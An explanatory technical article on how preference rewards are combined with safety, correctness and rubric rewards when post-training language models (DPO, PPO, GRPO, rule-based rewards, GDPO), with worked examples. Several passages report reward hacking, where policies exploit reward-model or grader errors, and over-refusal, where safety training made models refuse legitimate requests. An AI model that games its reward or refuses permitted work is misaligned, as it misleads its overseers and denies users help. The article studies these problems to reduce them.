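# Combining human preference objectives with auxiliary reward functions when aligning language models

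## What do human comparisons teach a model, and why add another reward?

A pretrained language model continues text, so it answers a question only when an answer happens to be a likely continuation. Developers turn it into an assistant during post-training. Much of this phase consists of showing people two responses to the same prompt, asking which they prefer, and adjusting the model to produce the preferred kind more often. The original methods for doing this are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers commonly add at least one other signal, such as a classifier that flags unsafe text, a program that checks arithmetic, or a penalty for length. The signals sometimes rank responses differently, and methods for combining them differ mainly in how they handle these conflicts.

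The model being trained is called the policy. It is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A preference reward is a score fitted to people's comparisons of responses, and an auxiliary reward is any other score the developer adds.

### From comparisons to a score

Each item of comparison data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person chose. One experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, a public set of 170,000 such items. OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Raters ranked several responses to each prompt, so a single prompt yielded many pairs.

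A mark records who won. It carries no information about whether either response was any good. To get from wins to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person picking one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

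$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give even odds. A one-point lead gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88 per cent.

The reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. They fit it by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data. The difference in brackets is the pair's margin. The loss is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so training mostly corrects pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order. Raters often record how strongly they prefer a response, but most developers discard this information. Meta used some of it for Llama 2 by requiring a larger margin when raters had a stronger preference,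 then dropped the term for Llama 3 because the gains shrank with scale, Lambert reports.

Since only differences enter the formula, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt without changing those preferences or the best policy. So a preference reward has no natural zero. A response that scores 2 ranks above one that scores 1 for the same prompt, but both may be terrible. A safety classifier's output, by contrast, is supposed to mean the same thing on every prompt. Adding the two is harmless within a prompt, where the constant drops out, but a single cut-off on the preference reward across all prompts depends on a zero point that the comparisons don't determine.

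### Raising the score without drifting too far

A reward model is accurate, at best, on text that resembles its training data. A policy that chases the score without restraint tends to wander off to places where the score is wrong. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a fixed reference model, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

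KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

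$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by −β, which changes the task to minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Substituting the definition of π\* turns that average into KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the solution is π = π\*.

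Under the best policy, each response's probability is the reference model's probability multiplied by e to the power r/β, then rescaled. With β at 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments, it multiplies them by about 22,000. Either way, every response the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability, so this objective makes unsafe answers rarer but cannot rule them out.

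Nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible response. Developers avoid computing it either by using reinforcement learning, which approaches the optimum by trial and error, or by rearranging the algebra so that Z(x) cancels out.

Early RLHF work usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method for robotics and games. The policy writes responses and the reward model scores them. A second network, the value function, estimates the score to expect, and the advantage measures how far the actual result exceeds that estimate. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities, typically at 0.8 and 1.2, so that a single update gains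 nothing by pushing a response further. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping raised the average normalised score to 0.82, from −0.39 with no limit on updates, although one task accounts for much of the negative score. Clipping limits how far each update moves from the policy just before it. The KL penalty, which developers of language models have usually applied token by token as part of the reward, limits how far the policy moves from the reference model over the whole run.

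Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, sampled 64 responses to each question and calculated each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become advantages of about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. This suits preference rewards well because the subtraction removes any constant that a prompt adds to all its scores. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. *OR Else* (2026) cites follow-up work, Dr. GRPO, which identified a bias in standard GRPO that can favour longer responses.

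### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the algebraic route. Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for π\* and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both contain the same β log Z(x), so the term that nobody can compute cancels. Writing y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, and putting the trainable policy π_θ in place of π\*, they obtain a loss that contains nothing but probabilities:

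$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the reward model's loss with β log(π_θ/π_ref) in place of the score. The policy also serves as the reward model, and training needs neither a separate scoring network nor new samples. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the most weight on pairs that the implied rewards rank in the wrong order.

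With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human-written references about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO at its best setting. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the result has not settled which method is better. In a 2026 edition of the book, Lambert says reinforcement learning still gives better results, despite the extra resources it requires, but admits that the advantage is hard to quantify.

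The training method also determines how developers can add another reward. PPO and GRPO can use any score that developers can compute for a finished response, so they can combine a second score with the first. The DPO loss doesn't take a separate reward score, so developers have to incorporate the second signal into the preference pairs or change the loss.

### What developers add

The most clear-cut auxiliary reward is a correctness test, in which a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against its tests. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that a correct answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0 or −1. Format rules work similarly, giving 1 if the response follows a required layout and 0 or −1 if it does not. Rules can also cover conduct. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) adds a rule-based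 safety score to the score from a reward model trained only for helpfulness.

A classifier learns to judge responses from labelled examples. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek trained one on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It scores each response on its own, without comparing it to another. A grader model is a language model that checks a response against written criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses one for research reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. Such rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no single right answer, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

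Style and length measures are often the crudest auxiliary rewards. DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, for example, is the share of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the target language. Auxiliary and preference rewards can also overlap, as in Step 3.5 Flash, which builds a length penalty into the preference reward model itself. The preferences do not always come from humans. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward came from 66,000 pairs that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had judged four times each.

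In DeepSeek-R1's last stage of reinforcement learning, the total reward is simply the sum of a reasoning term, a general term and the language term. Each general prompt belongs to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and its responses receive only the matching score. The safety classifier and the helpfulness model therefore never grade the same response, so the formula doesn't have to resolve conflicts between their scores.

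### Why comparisons are not enough

Human comparisons carry little information about some aims. For example, a rater who reads two long derivations may pick the clearer one and miss a sign error in it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable by a program wherever possible. The program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that the policy can exploit. The guide adds that programs mostly can't check open-ended helpfulness.

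DeepSeek's results illustrate both points. The company first trained a model, R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards alone. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but its reasoning mixed English with Chinese and it was weak at writing and general questions. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the report, gives scores for each later stage. In the final stage, which mixed correctness and preference rewards, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers the model's answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and the score on the similar Arena-Hard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The mathematics score rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. The preference scores may overstate the improvement, since DeepSeek collected its training pairs with Arena-Hard's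 prompt format and so probably trained towards the kind of judgement that the benchmark rewards. It also used the preference reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better.

Other aims change after labelling ends, but the comparisons reflect the instructions raters followed at the time. If a developer later decides that the model should answer a class of medical questions it used to decline, the old labels will still favour declining. Collecting new labels takes much longer than rewriting a rule or a grader's criteria.

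Some aims also conflict with what raters like. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, attributes sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, to training for helpfulness alone. Length can also bias comparisons, so DeepSeek made sure that chosen and rejected responses were similar in length to keep its reward model from learning to favour longer ones. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, GPT-4 showed a similar bias as a judge when given a simple prompt, favouring longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

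A preference reward can also correct an auxiliary one. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's model trained mainly on a checkable instruction-following reward. Poor responses could still earn that reward by following the instructions literally, so the developers added a penalty based on a reward model's score. The penalty worked best when each prompt had its own threshold, taken from the average score of eight responses by a stronger model. One would expect this, since preference rewards have no fixed zero.

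### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt asks about something dangerous and the policy has only three possible responses. Response A is thorough and unsafe, B is partial and safe, and C is a refusal. The preference reward scores them 2, 1 and 0, and the safety reward scores them 0, 1 and 1. The reference model assigns all three equal probability, and β is 1.

The two rewards conflict when they rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. They conflict on A and B and on A and C, but not on B and C, because people prefer B and the safety reward gives both responses the same score.

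The simplest way to combine the rewards is a weighted sum, which multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the preference weight is 1 and the safety weight is w, the totals are 2 for A, 1 + w for B and w for C. The formula for the optimal policy converts these totals into shares of responses.

| Response | Preference reward | Safety reward | Share at w = 0 | Share at w = 1 | Share at w = 2 | Share at w = 4 |
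|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, unsafe | 2 | 0 | 66.5% | 42.2% | 21.2% | 3.5% |
| B: partial, safe | 1 | 1 | 24.5% | 42.2% | 57.6% | 70.5% |
| C: refusal | 0 | 1 | 9.0% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 25.9% |

Raising the weight from 0 to 2 cuts the unsafe share by more than two thirds, but it also more than doubles refusals, from 9.0 to 21.2 per cent. If the model should have answered with B, each of these refusals is an over-refusal. The safety reward gives B and C the same bonus, so both grow in proportion, and B stays about 2.7 times as common as C at any weight.

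The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Of the three responses, A and B lie on it, but C does not, because B is just as safe and people like it more. The policy at w = 2, which averages 1.00 on preference and 0.79 on safety, is also off the front. Another policy could give A the same 21.2 per cent of the time, never refuse, and score 1.21 on preference with no loss of safety. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy from reaching that score, because the penalty grows when a policy drops a response that the reference model gives a third of the time. If closeness to the reference model is counted as a third objective, the trained policy is on the front.

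Putting more weight on safety will not remove the refusals. As w grows without limit, A's share approaches zero and C's approaches 26.9 per cent. Halving β to 0.5 at w = 2 reduces refusals and unsafe answers to 10.7 per cent each, but it also gives the policy more freedom to exploit errors in the reward models. The other remedy is a safety reward that distinguishes refusals from safe answers.

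## How is a rule-based safety reward added to a preference reward?

OpenAI combines its rule-based safety reward with the preference reward in a weighted sum, and most of the design work went into choosing the weights. The rule-based reward scores refusals and safe answers differently, because giving both the same bonus could not move a policy from one to the other. *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that OpenAI had used the technique since the launch of GPT-4.

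### A forerunner: Sparrow

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a dialogue agent that DeepMind built on Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter language model. Sparrow had 23 short rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. People picked the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference reward model. People were also given a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and recorded whether they had succeeded. These records trained a rule model that estimates the probability that a dialogue breaks a given rule.

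A preference score can be any number, while a rule score lies between 0 and 1. Sparrow's developers averaged the rule scores, standardised the average and the preference score separately with a running mean and standard deviation, and added them. This is convenient, but it makes the relative weight of the two depend on how much each happens to vary. With a single rule scored 0 or 1, if 1 per cent of responses break it, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and a violation lowers the combined reward by about 10 points. If 20 per cent break it, the standard deviation is 0.4 and a violation lowers the reward by only 2.5 points. The penalty for each violation is therefore smallest when violations are common, which is probably not what anyone would choose.

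Training Sparrow on the preference reward alone made raters like its replies much more, but the replies also broke more rules. Adding both the rule reward and adversarial dialogues to the training produced the fewest violations, and raters still clearly preferred the replies to those of the untrained baseline.

### From a written policy to a score

Sparrow needed more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations, and its developers did not fit the combined reward so that it ranked responses correctly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Tong Mu, Alec Helyar and colleagues, addresses both issues.

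The method starts from two documents, a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. The behaviour policy assigns each category one of three types of response. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, for people who may harm themselves, also acknowledges the person's emotional state. The third type is to comply, and it applies to many requests that only look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text.

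The researchers break these policies into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They had noticed that language models answer narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy. A grader model reads the prompt and response, and the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" give each proposition's score. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. The largest grader averaged 93.6 per cent accuracy on these responses and the smallest 43.8 per cent, so the method needs a strong grader.

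Multiplying the relevant probabilities also gives a score for each of five overall classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". Together these make 18 to 23 features φ_i, depending on the type of response the prompt calls for. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\text{pref}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

where R_pref is a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data.

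One weak point is the automatic classifier that decides, before any grading, which type of response each training prompt calls for. Human labellers agreed with it on 85 per cent of the prompts it marked for compliance, 90 per cent of those it marked for hard refusals and 96 per cent of those it marked for soft refusals. When the classifier is wrong, a more accurate grader pushes the policy more reliably towards the wrong type of response.

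### Fitting the weights to a ranking

To choose the weights, the researchers needed responses in a known order of quality. They had a model write four for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that it should refuse, these might be one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. For every pair in which the policy ranks y_a above y_b, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

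This hinge loss is zero when the better response leads by at least one point, and rises by one for every point the lead falls short of that. The reward model stays fixed while the weights change. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

In the earlier example of a prompt with three responses, the preference reward scores the unsafe answer A at 2, the partial safe answer B at 1 and the refusal C at 0. Suppose the policy ranks B first, C second and A last. The safety reward assigns a weight to each of two propositions, "contains disallowed content", which is true only of A, and "refuses", which is true only of C. With both weights at zero, the loss is 2 for the pair B and A, 3 for C and A, and zero for B and C. A weight of −2 on disallowed content reduces the first loss to zero but leaves a loss of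 1 for the second pair. At −3, every loss is zero, and the total rewards for A, B and C are −1, 1 and 0.

Those weights suit only that reward model. The table compares it with one that ranks the responses the same way but on twice the scale, and with an over-cautious one that scores refusals highest. The "fitted weights" are those with the smallest sum of squares that bring the loss to zero. As before, the shares assume that β is 1 and that the reference model gives each response equal probability.

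| Reward model | Scores for A, B, C | Fitted weights: disallowed, refusal | Shares of A, B, C with fitted weights | Shares of A, B, C with weights −3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 0 | −3, 0 | 9.0%, 66.5%, 24.5% | 9.0%, 66.5%, 24.5% |
| Doubled scale | 4, 2, 0 | −4, +1 | 9.0%, 66.5%, 24.5% | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% |
| Over-cautious | 0, 1, 2 | −1, −2 | 9.0%, 66.5%, 24.5% | 0.5%, 26.8%, 72.7% |

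Refitting the rule weights gives the same policy in every case. Reusing the original weights nearly triples the share of unsafe responses in the second case and produces a model that mostly refuses in the third. A developer who retrains the reward model therefore has to refit the rule weights too.

In practice, about twenty weights have to work for thousands of prompts, so they can't rank every pair of responses correctly. With the largest grader, a worse response outranked the ideal one in 0.3 per cent of test comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5 per cent for soft refusals and 1.5 per cent for compliance. With the smallest grader, the compliance figure was 33 per cent.

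The researchers also penalised large weights, as heavily as they could without increasing these errors. OpenAI says the aim was to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final score more than necessary, so that the preference reward could still guide things like writing style. The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand, which generally led to more over-refusals, although some of the resulting models were safer.

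### What the rules changed

The main experiment compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. The first was trained on helpfulness data alone, the second also used safety comparisons from experienced annotators, and the third replaced those comparisons with the rules. Researchers who knew the content policy well judged the responses without knowing which model produced them, on 283 prompts that called for compliance and 70 that called for a hard refusal. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two scores, and the ± figures are standard errors.

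| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% ± 1.3 | 98.1% ± 0.8 | 95.8% ± 0.8 |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% ± 2.2 | 91.7% ± 1.3 |
| With rules | 97.3% ± 0.9 | 97.0% ± 1.0 | 97.1% ± 0.7 |

The model trained with rules scored clearly higher on the combined score than the one trained with human safety data, but only 1.3 points higher than the helpful-only model, a difference that could be chance. The safety gain is easier to see on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as safe 85.7 per cent of the helpful-only model's responses, 95.2 per cent with rules and 98.8 per cent with human data. The model trained with human data was therefore the safest, but it refused many more legitimate requests.

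Part of that loss came from how OpenAI collected the data. The first model trained on it refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparison sets for safe prompts contained a refusal that annotators could mark down, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training set, but that was enough to cause this. The 84.7 per cent in the table comes from a second attempt, after the researchers had added refusals as bad examples. A better-balanced set might have narrowed the gap further. The rules avoid this problem because they penalise over-refusals as the policy produces them in training.

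Developers can also use written rules to label comparisons, then train the reward model on those labels. Li, Gao and colleagues did this with a pool of 100 rules in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025). For each pair of responses, a selector picks five rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the responses differ most. In January 2025, their 8-billion-parameter reward model ranked first for safety on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Rules can evidently produce good labels, but changing a rule later means relabelling the data and retraining the reward model, not just refitting a few weights.

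Two further experiments on smaller policies show what each half of the sum contributes. Removing the preference reward on safety-related prompts, leaving only the rules, slightly increased over-refusals. Adding rules to the reward model trained on human safety data, which already leaned towards refusing, cut over-refusals by about 16 percentage points. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, adding rules cut them by about 10 points and also improved safety. These are real examples of the over-cautious row in the first table, where the fit puts a negative weight on refusing.

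### The same grader in training and evaluation

OpenAI's internal automatic evaluation uses the same grader and propositions as the training reward, so a policy that learned to exploit the grader's errors would also score well on the evaluation. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two could be correlated, but they point out that the evaluation uses new prompts and simple yes-or-no labels instead of the fitted weights. They add that the grader is accurate on the hand-labelled responses and that people and other classifiers also checked the results.

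The first parts of this reply are weak. A trick that exploits the grader on one prompt may well work on another, and the hand-labelled responses were synthetic, so they may not contain the tricks that a policy discovers during training. The human evaluation is much better evidence. People gave the rule-trained model scores of 97.3 and 97.0 per cent, while the grader gave it 94.0 and 95.0 per cent on a different set of prompts, so there is no sign here that the grader overrated the model.

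### Transforming rewards before adding them

Fitting calibrates the two rewards against each other only for responses like those in the fitting data. Because the total is still linear, a high enough preference reward can outweigh any penalty, and reinforcement learning is good at finding responses where this happens. In the example, an unsafe response that scored 6 on preference would total 3 after its penalty, more than the safe answer's total.

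*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) transforms each reward before adding it. The goal is to train a model to sample from the reference model's good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target distribution is proportional to π_ref(y|x) multiplied by the probability that y is good. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(u/β), where u is the reward. When β is 1, the two match if u is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. Other values of β only make the filter for good responses stricter or looser.

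The remaining step is to define "good". Wang and colleagues count a response as good if it would win a comparison with some reference response to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that, so the transformed reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary constant that each prompt can add to a preference reward. The log-sigmoid then flattens the reward above the reference and leaves it nearly linear far below. Suppose one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. Training on raw scores with β at 1 multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about ten, although few people would notice the improvement and it may be an error in the reward model. Training on the transformed scores multiplies that relative probability by 1.01.

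A response should be good on both rewards. If the two judgements are independent for a given prompt and response, the probability that the response is good on both is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so adding the transformed rewards gives the log-probability that the response is good on both.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which one response has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. Each response's raw scores, relative to the references, add up to about 4.39, so a plain sum ranks them equally. The transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, because its chance of being good on both properties is 0.81, compared with about 0.45 for the other response.

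The reference levels act as weights. Lowering the level for one reward makes that reward flatten out earlier, so training focuses more on the other. For helpfulness alone, the researchers set the level at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness alone, they used the score of a canned refusal. When they combined the two rewards, they lowered the helpfulness level to either the median or the 75th percentile.

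They tested the sum of transformed rewards on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Success meant scoring above the starting model's median on both properties, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The transformed sum did better at every distance from the starting model than a weighted sum of raw rewards, even though they tried nine weightings and reported the best. It also did better when, instead of training the model, they picked the top-scoring response from up to 191 samples. This method leaves less room to exploit the reward model, so they attribute most of its gain to favoring responses with both properties. In separate tests on one reward at a time, the transformation reduced habits such as turning answers into lists or telling people to see a professional.

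The measure of success suits the method because both favour responses that meet two criteria, so a developer with different priorities might see a smaller benefit. Centring also matters, because the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw reward.

The transformed sum can also be higher for an unsafe response than for a safe one. For example, an unsafe response might have a 0.5 chance of being helpful enough and a 0.01 chance of being safe enough, while a useless one has chances of 0.001 and 0.99. The products of these chances are 0.005 and about 0.001, so the sum is higher for the unsafe response. OpenAI later changed the form of the reward with safe-completion training.

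Sparrow had a version of this formula in 2022. When answering, it could draw eight candidate replies and choose the one with the highest value of

$$\sigma(r - \bar r)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

where r is the preference score, r̄ its average on a validation set, and p_i the estimated probability that the reply keeps rule i. The logarithm is a log-sigmoid preference reward plus the average log-probability of keeping the rules. Multiplication makes a single bad violation count for more. With 23 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one and keeps the rest loses about 4 per cent under an ordinary average, and about 18 per cent under this product if p for the broken rule is 0.01.

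### Written rubrics since 2025

Newer systems often use criteria written separately for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites OpenAI's rules as an early demonstration that natural-language criteria can serve directly as rewards. The survey's basic rubric reward is also a weighted sum, with one score for each criterion.

The closest successor to the combination of rules and preferences comes from creative writing. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, trained a preference reward model on 200,000 comparisons of written work. A second model turns the user's instructions into a checklist and passes a response only if it meets every item. Instead of a fixed weight, they calculate a new penalty for each group of responses to a prompt, large enough to put every violator below the group's average before GRPO normalises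 the scores. For n responses of which k violate a constraint, the penalty is at least

$$\delta = \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where r_max is the highest score among the violators and γ is the required gap. Suppose three responses have scores that add up to 19, one of them violates a constraint with a score of 8, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The violator drops to 4 and the group average to 5, so training makes the violator less likely however well written it is.

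On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the preference reward alone lowered the score on ComplexBench, a test of following complex instructions, from 74.8 to 68.4 per cent. An equal-weight average of the two rewards scored 73.9, and the adaptive penalty scored 79.0. The writing score, out of 10, was 7.1 with the average and 7.9 with the penalty. The pattern mostly held on three other models, although the average scored higher than the penalty on ComplexBench for the weakest of them. Only equal weights were tested for the average, so a better-tuned weighting might close some of the gap.

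*BaseReward* (2025), which covers models that handle both images and text, combines the signals more simply. A response that matches the known answer earns 1, and any other response earns the sigmoid of its preference score, which is always below 1. Wrong answers are therefore ranked by preference, but none can score above a correct answer. This hybrid produced larger gains than either reward alone.

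General-purpose models mix these sources too. *GLM-4.5* (2025) combines fixed rules, a reward model trained on human preferences and a critique model. *GLM-5* (2026) justifies such mixtures on the grounds that rules are precise but cover only what a developer can express as a rule, while language-model graders are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

Other researchers use rubrics within the preference judgement. The judge in *C2* (2026) first classifies a rubric as helpful or misleading, and compares the responses without the rubric if it is misleading. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics whose weighted score ranks the report that people preferred first, whereas OpenAI adjusts weights until the total reward matches a written policy.

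Some methods drop the separate preference reward model. *Open Rubric System* (2026) compares responses under written principles and averages 89.4 on four tests of agreement with human preferences, against 84.3 for the best conventional open reward model. *RUBAS* (2026) applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, also as an alternative to preference rewards. Objectives can still conflict without the second score, because a plain sum of criteria lets a response make up for one failure by passing several easier items. To limit this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) merges 20 to 30 criteria into two to five broader ones, each of which a response passes or fails as a whole. A simpler variant keeps the original criteria but gives credit for a group only when a response meets every criterion in it.

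## What is lost when several rewards are normalised together?

Choosing the weights in a sum does not settle how strongly each reward affects training, because GRPO rescales the totals within each group of responses. For response j with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the usual procedure adds first and normalises second:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}, \qquad R_j = r_{1,j} + \dots + r_{n,j}$$

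With more than one reward, this procedure removes differences that the developer may have wanted to keep.

### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, start with the smallest possible case. The policy writes two responses, and two tests each award 0 or 1. If the first response fails both tests and the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, and the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the group size. Dividing by the full group size gives −1 and 1 in both cases.)

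Training still moves the policy towards the better response here, but a response that wins on both tests moves it no further than a response that wins on one.

Responses within a group can also become indistinguishable. In the earlier example, the thorough unsafe answer A scores 2 for preference and 0 for safety, and the partial safe answer B scores 1 for each. Their totals are equal, so training raises both equally. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that in general GRPO uses only the weighted total, however a response earned it.

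The reward that varies most tends to dominate the advantage. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are uncorrelated and groups are large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

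The same researchers trained a small Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, the share of outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7 to 68.7 per cent, because such text scored well for readability. Normalising the rewards separately reduced the share to 5.6 per cent. Adding a simple penalty for text in the wrong language to ordinary GRPO reduced it to 1.2 per cent, so the readability reward was part of the problem.

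### Normalising each reward before adding

NVIDIA's remedy is Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group, then adds them, with optional weights:

$$A_j = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,j} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Ichihara and colleagues proposed the same step, with equal weights, four months earlier. GDPO then normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts. Each group's advantages already average to zero, so this last step only rescales them. The rescaling stops updates from growing as developers add rewards, and Liu, Dong and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge without it.

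In the two-response example, totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, while totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and 0.71. The next table applies both procedures to the earlier prompt, assuming the policy samples each of the three responses once and the rewards have equal weight.

| Response | Preference, safety | Added first | Added first, preference scale doubled | Normalised first |
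|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thorough, unsafe | 2, 0 | 0.58 | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| B: partial, safe | 1, 1 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| C: refusal | 0, 1 | −1.15 | −1.09 | −0.42 |

If the rewards are added before they are normalised, doubling the reward model's scale makes training favour the unsafe answer most. Normalising each reward before adding them gives the same result at either scale, and only B gains.

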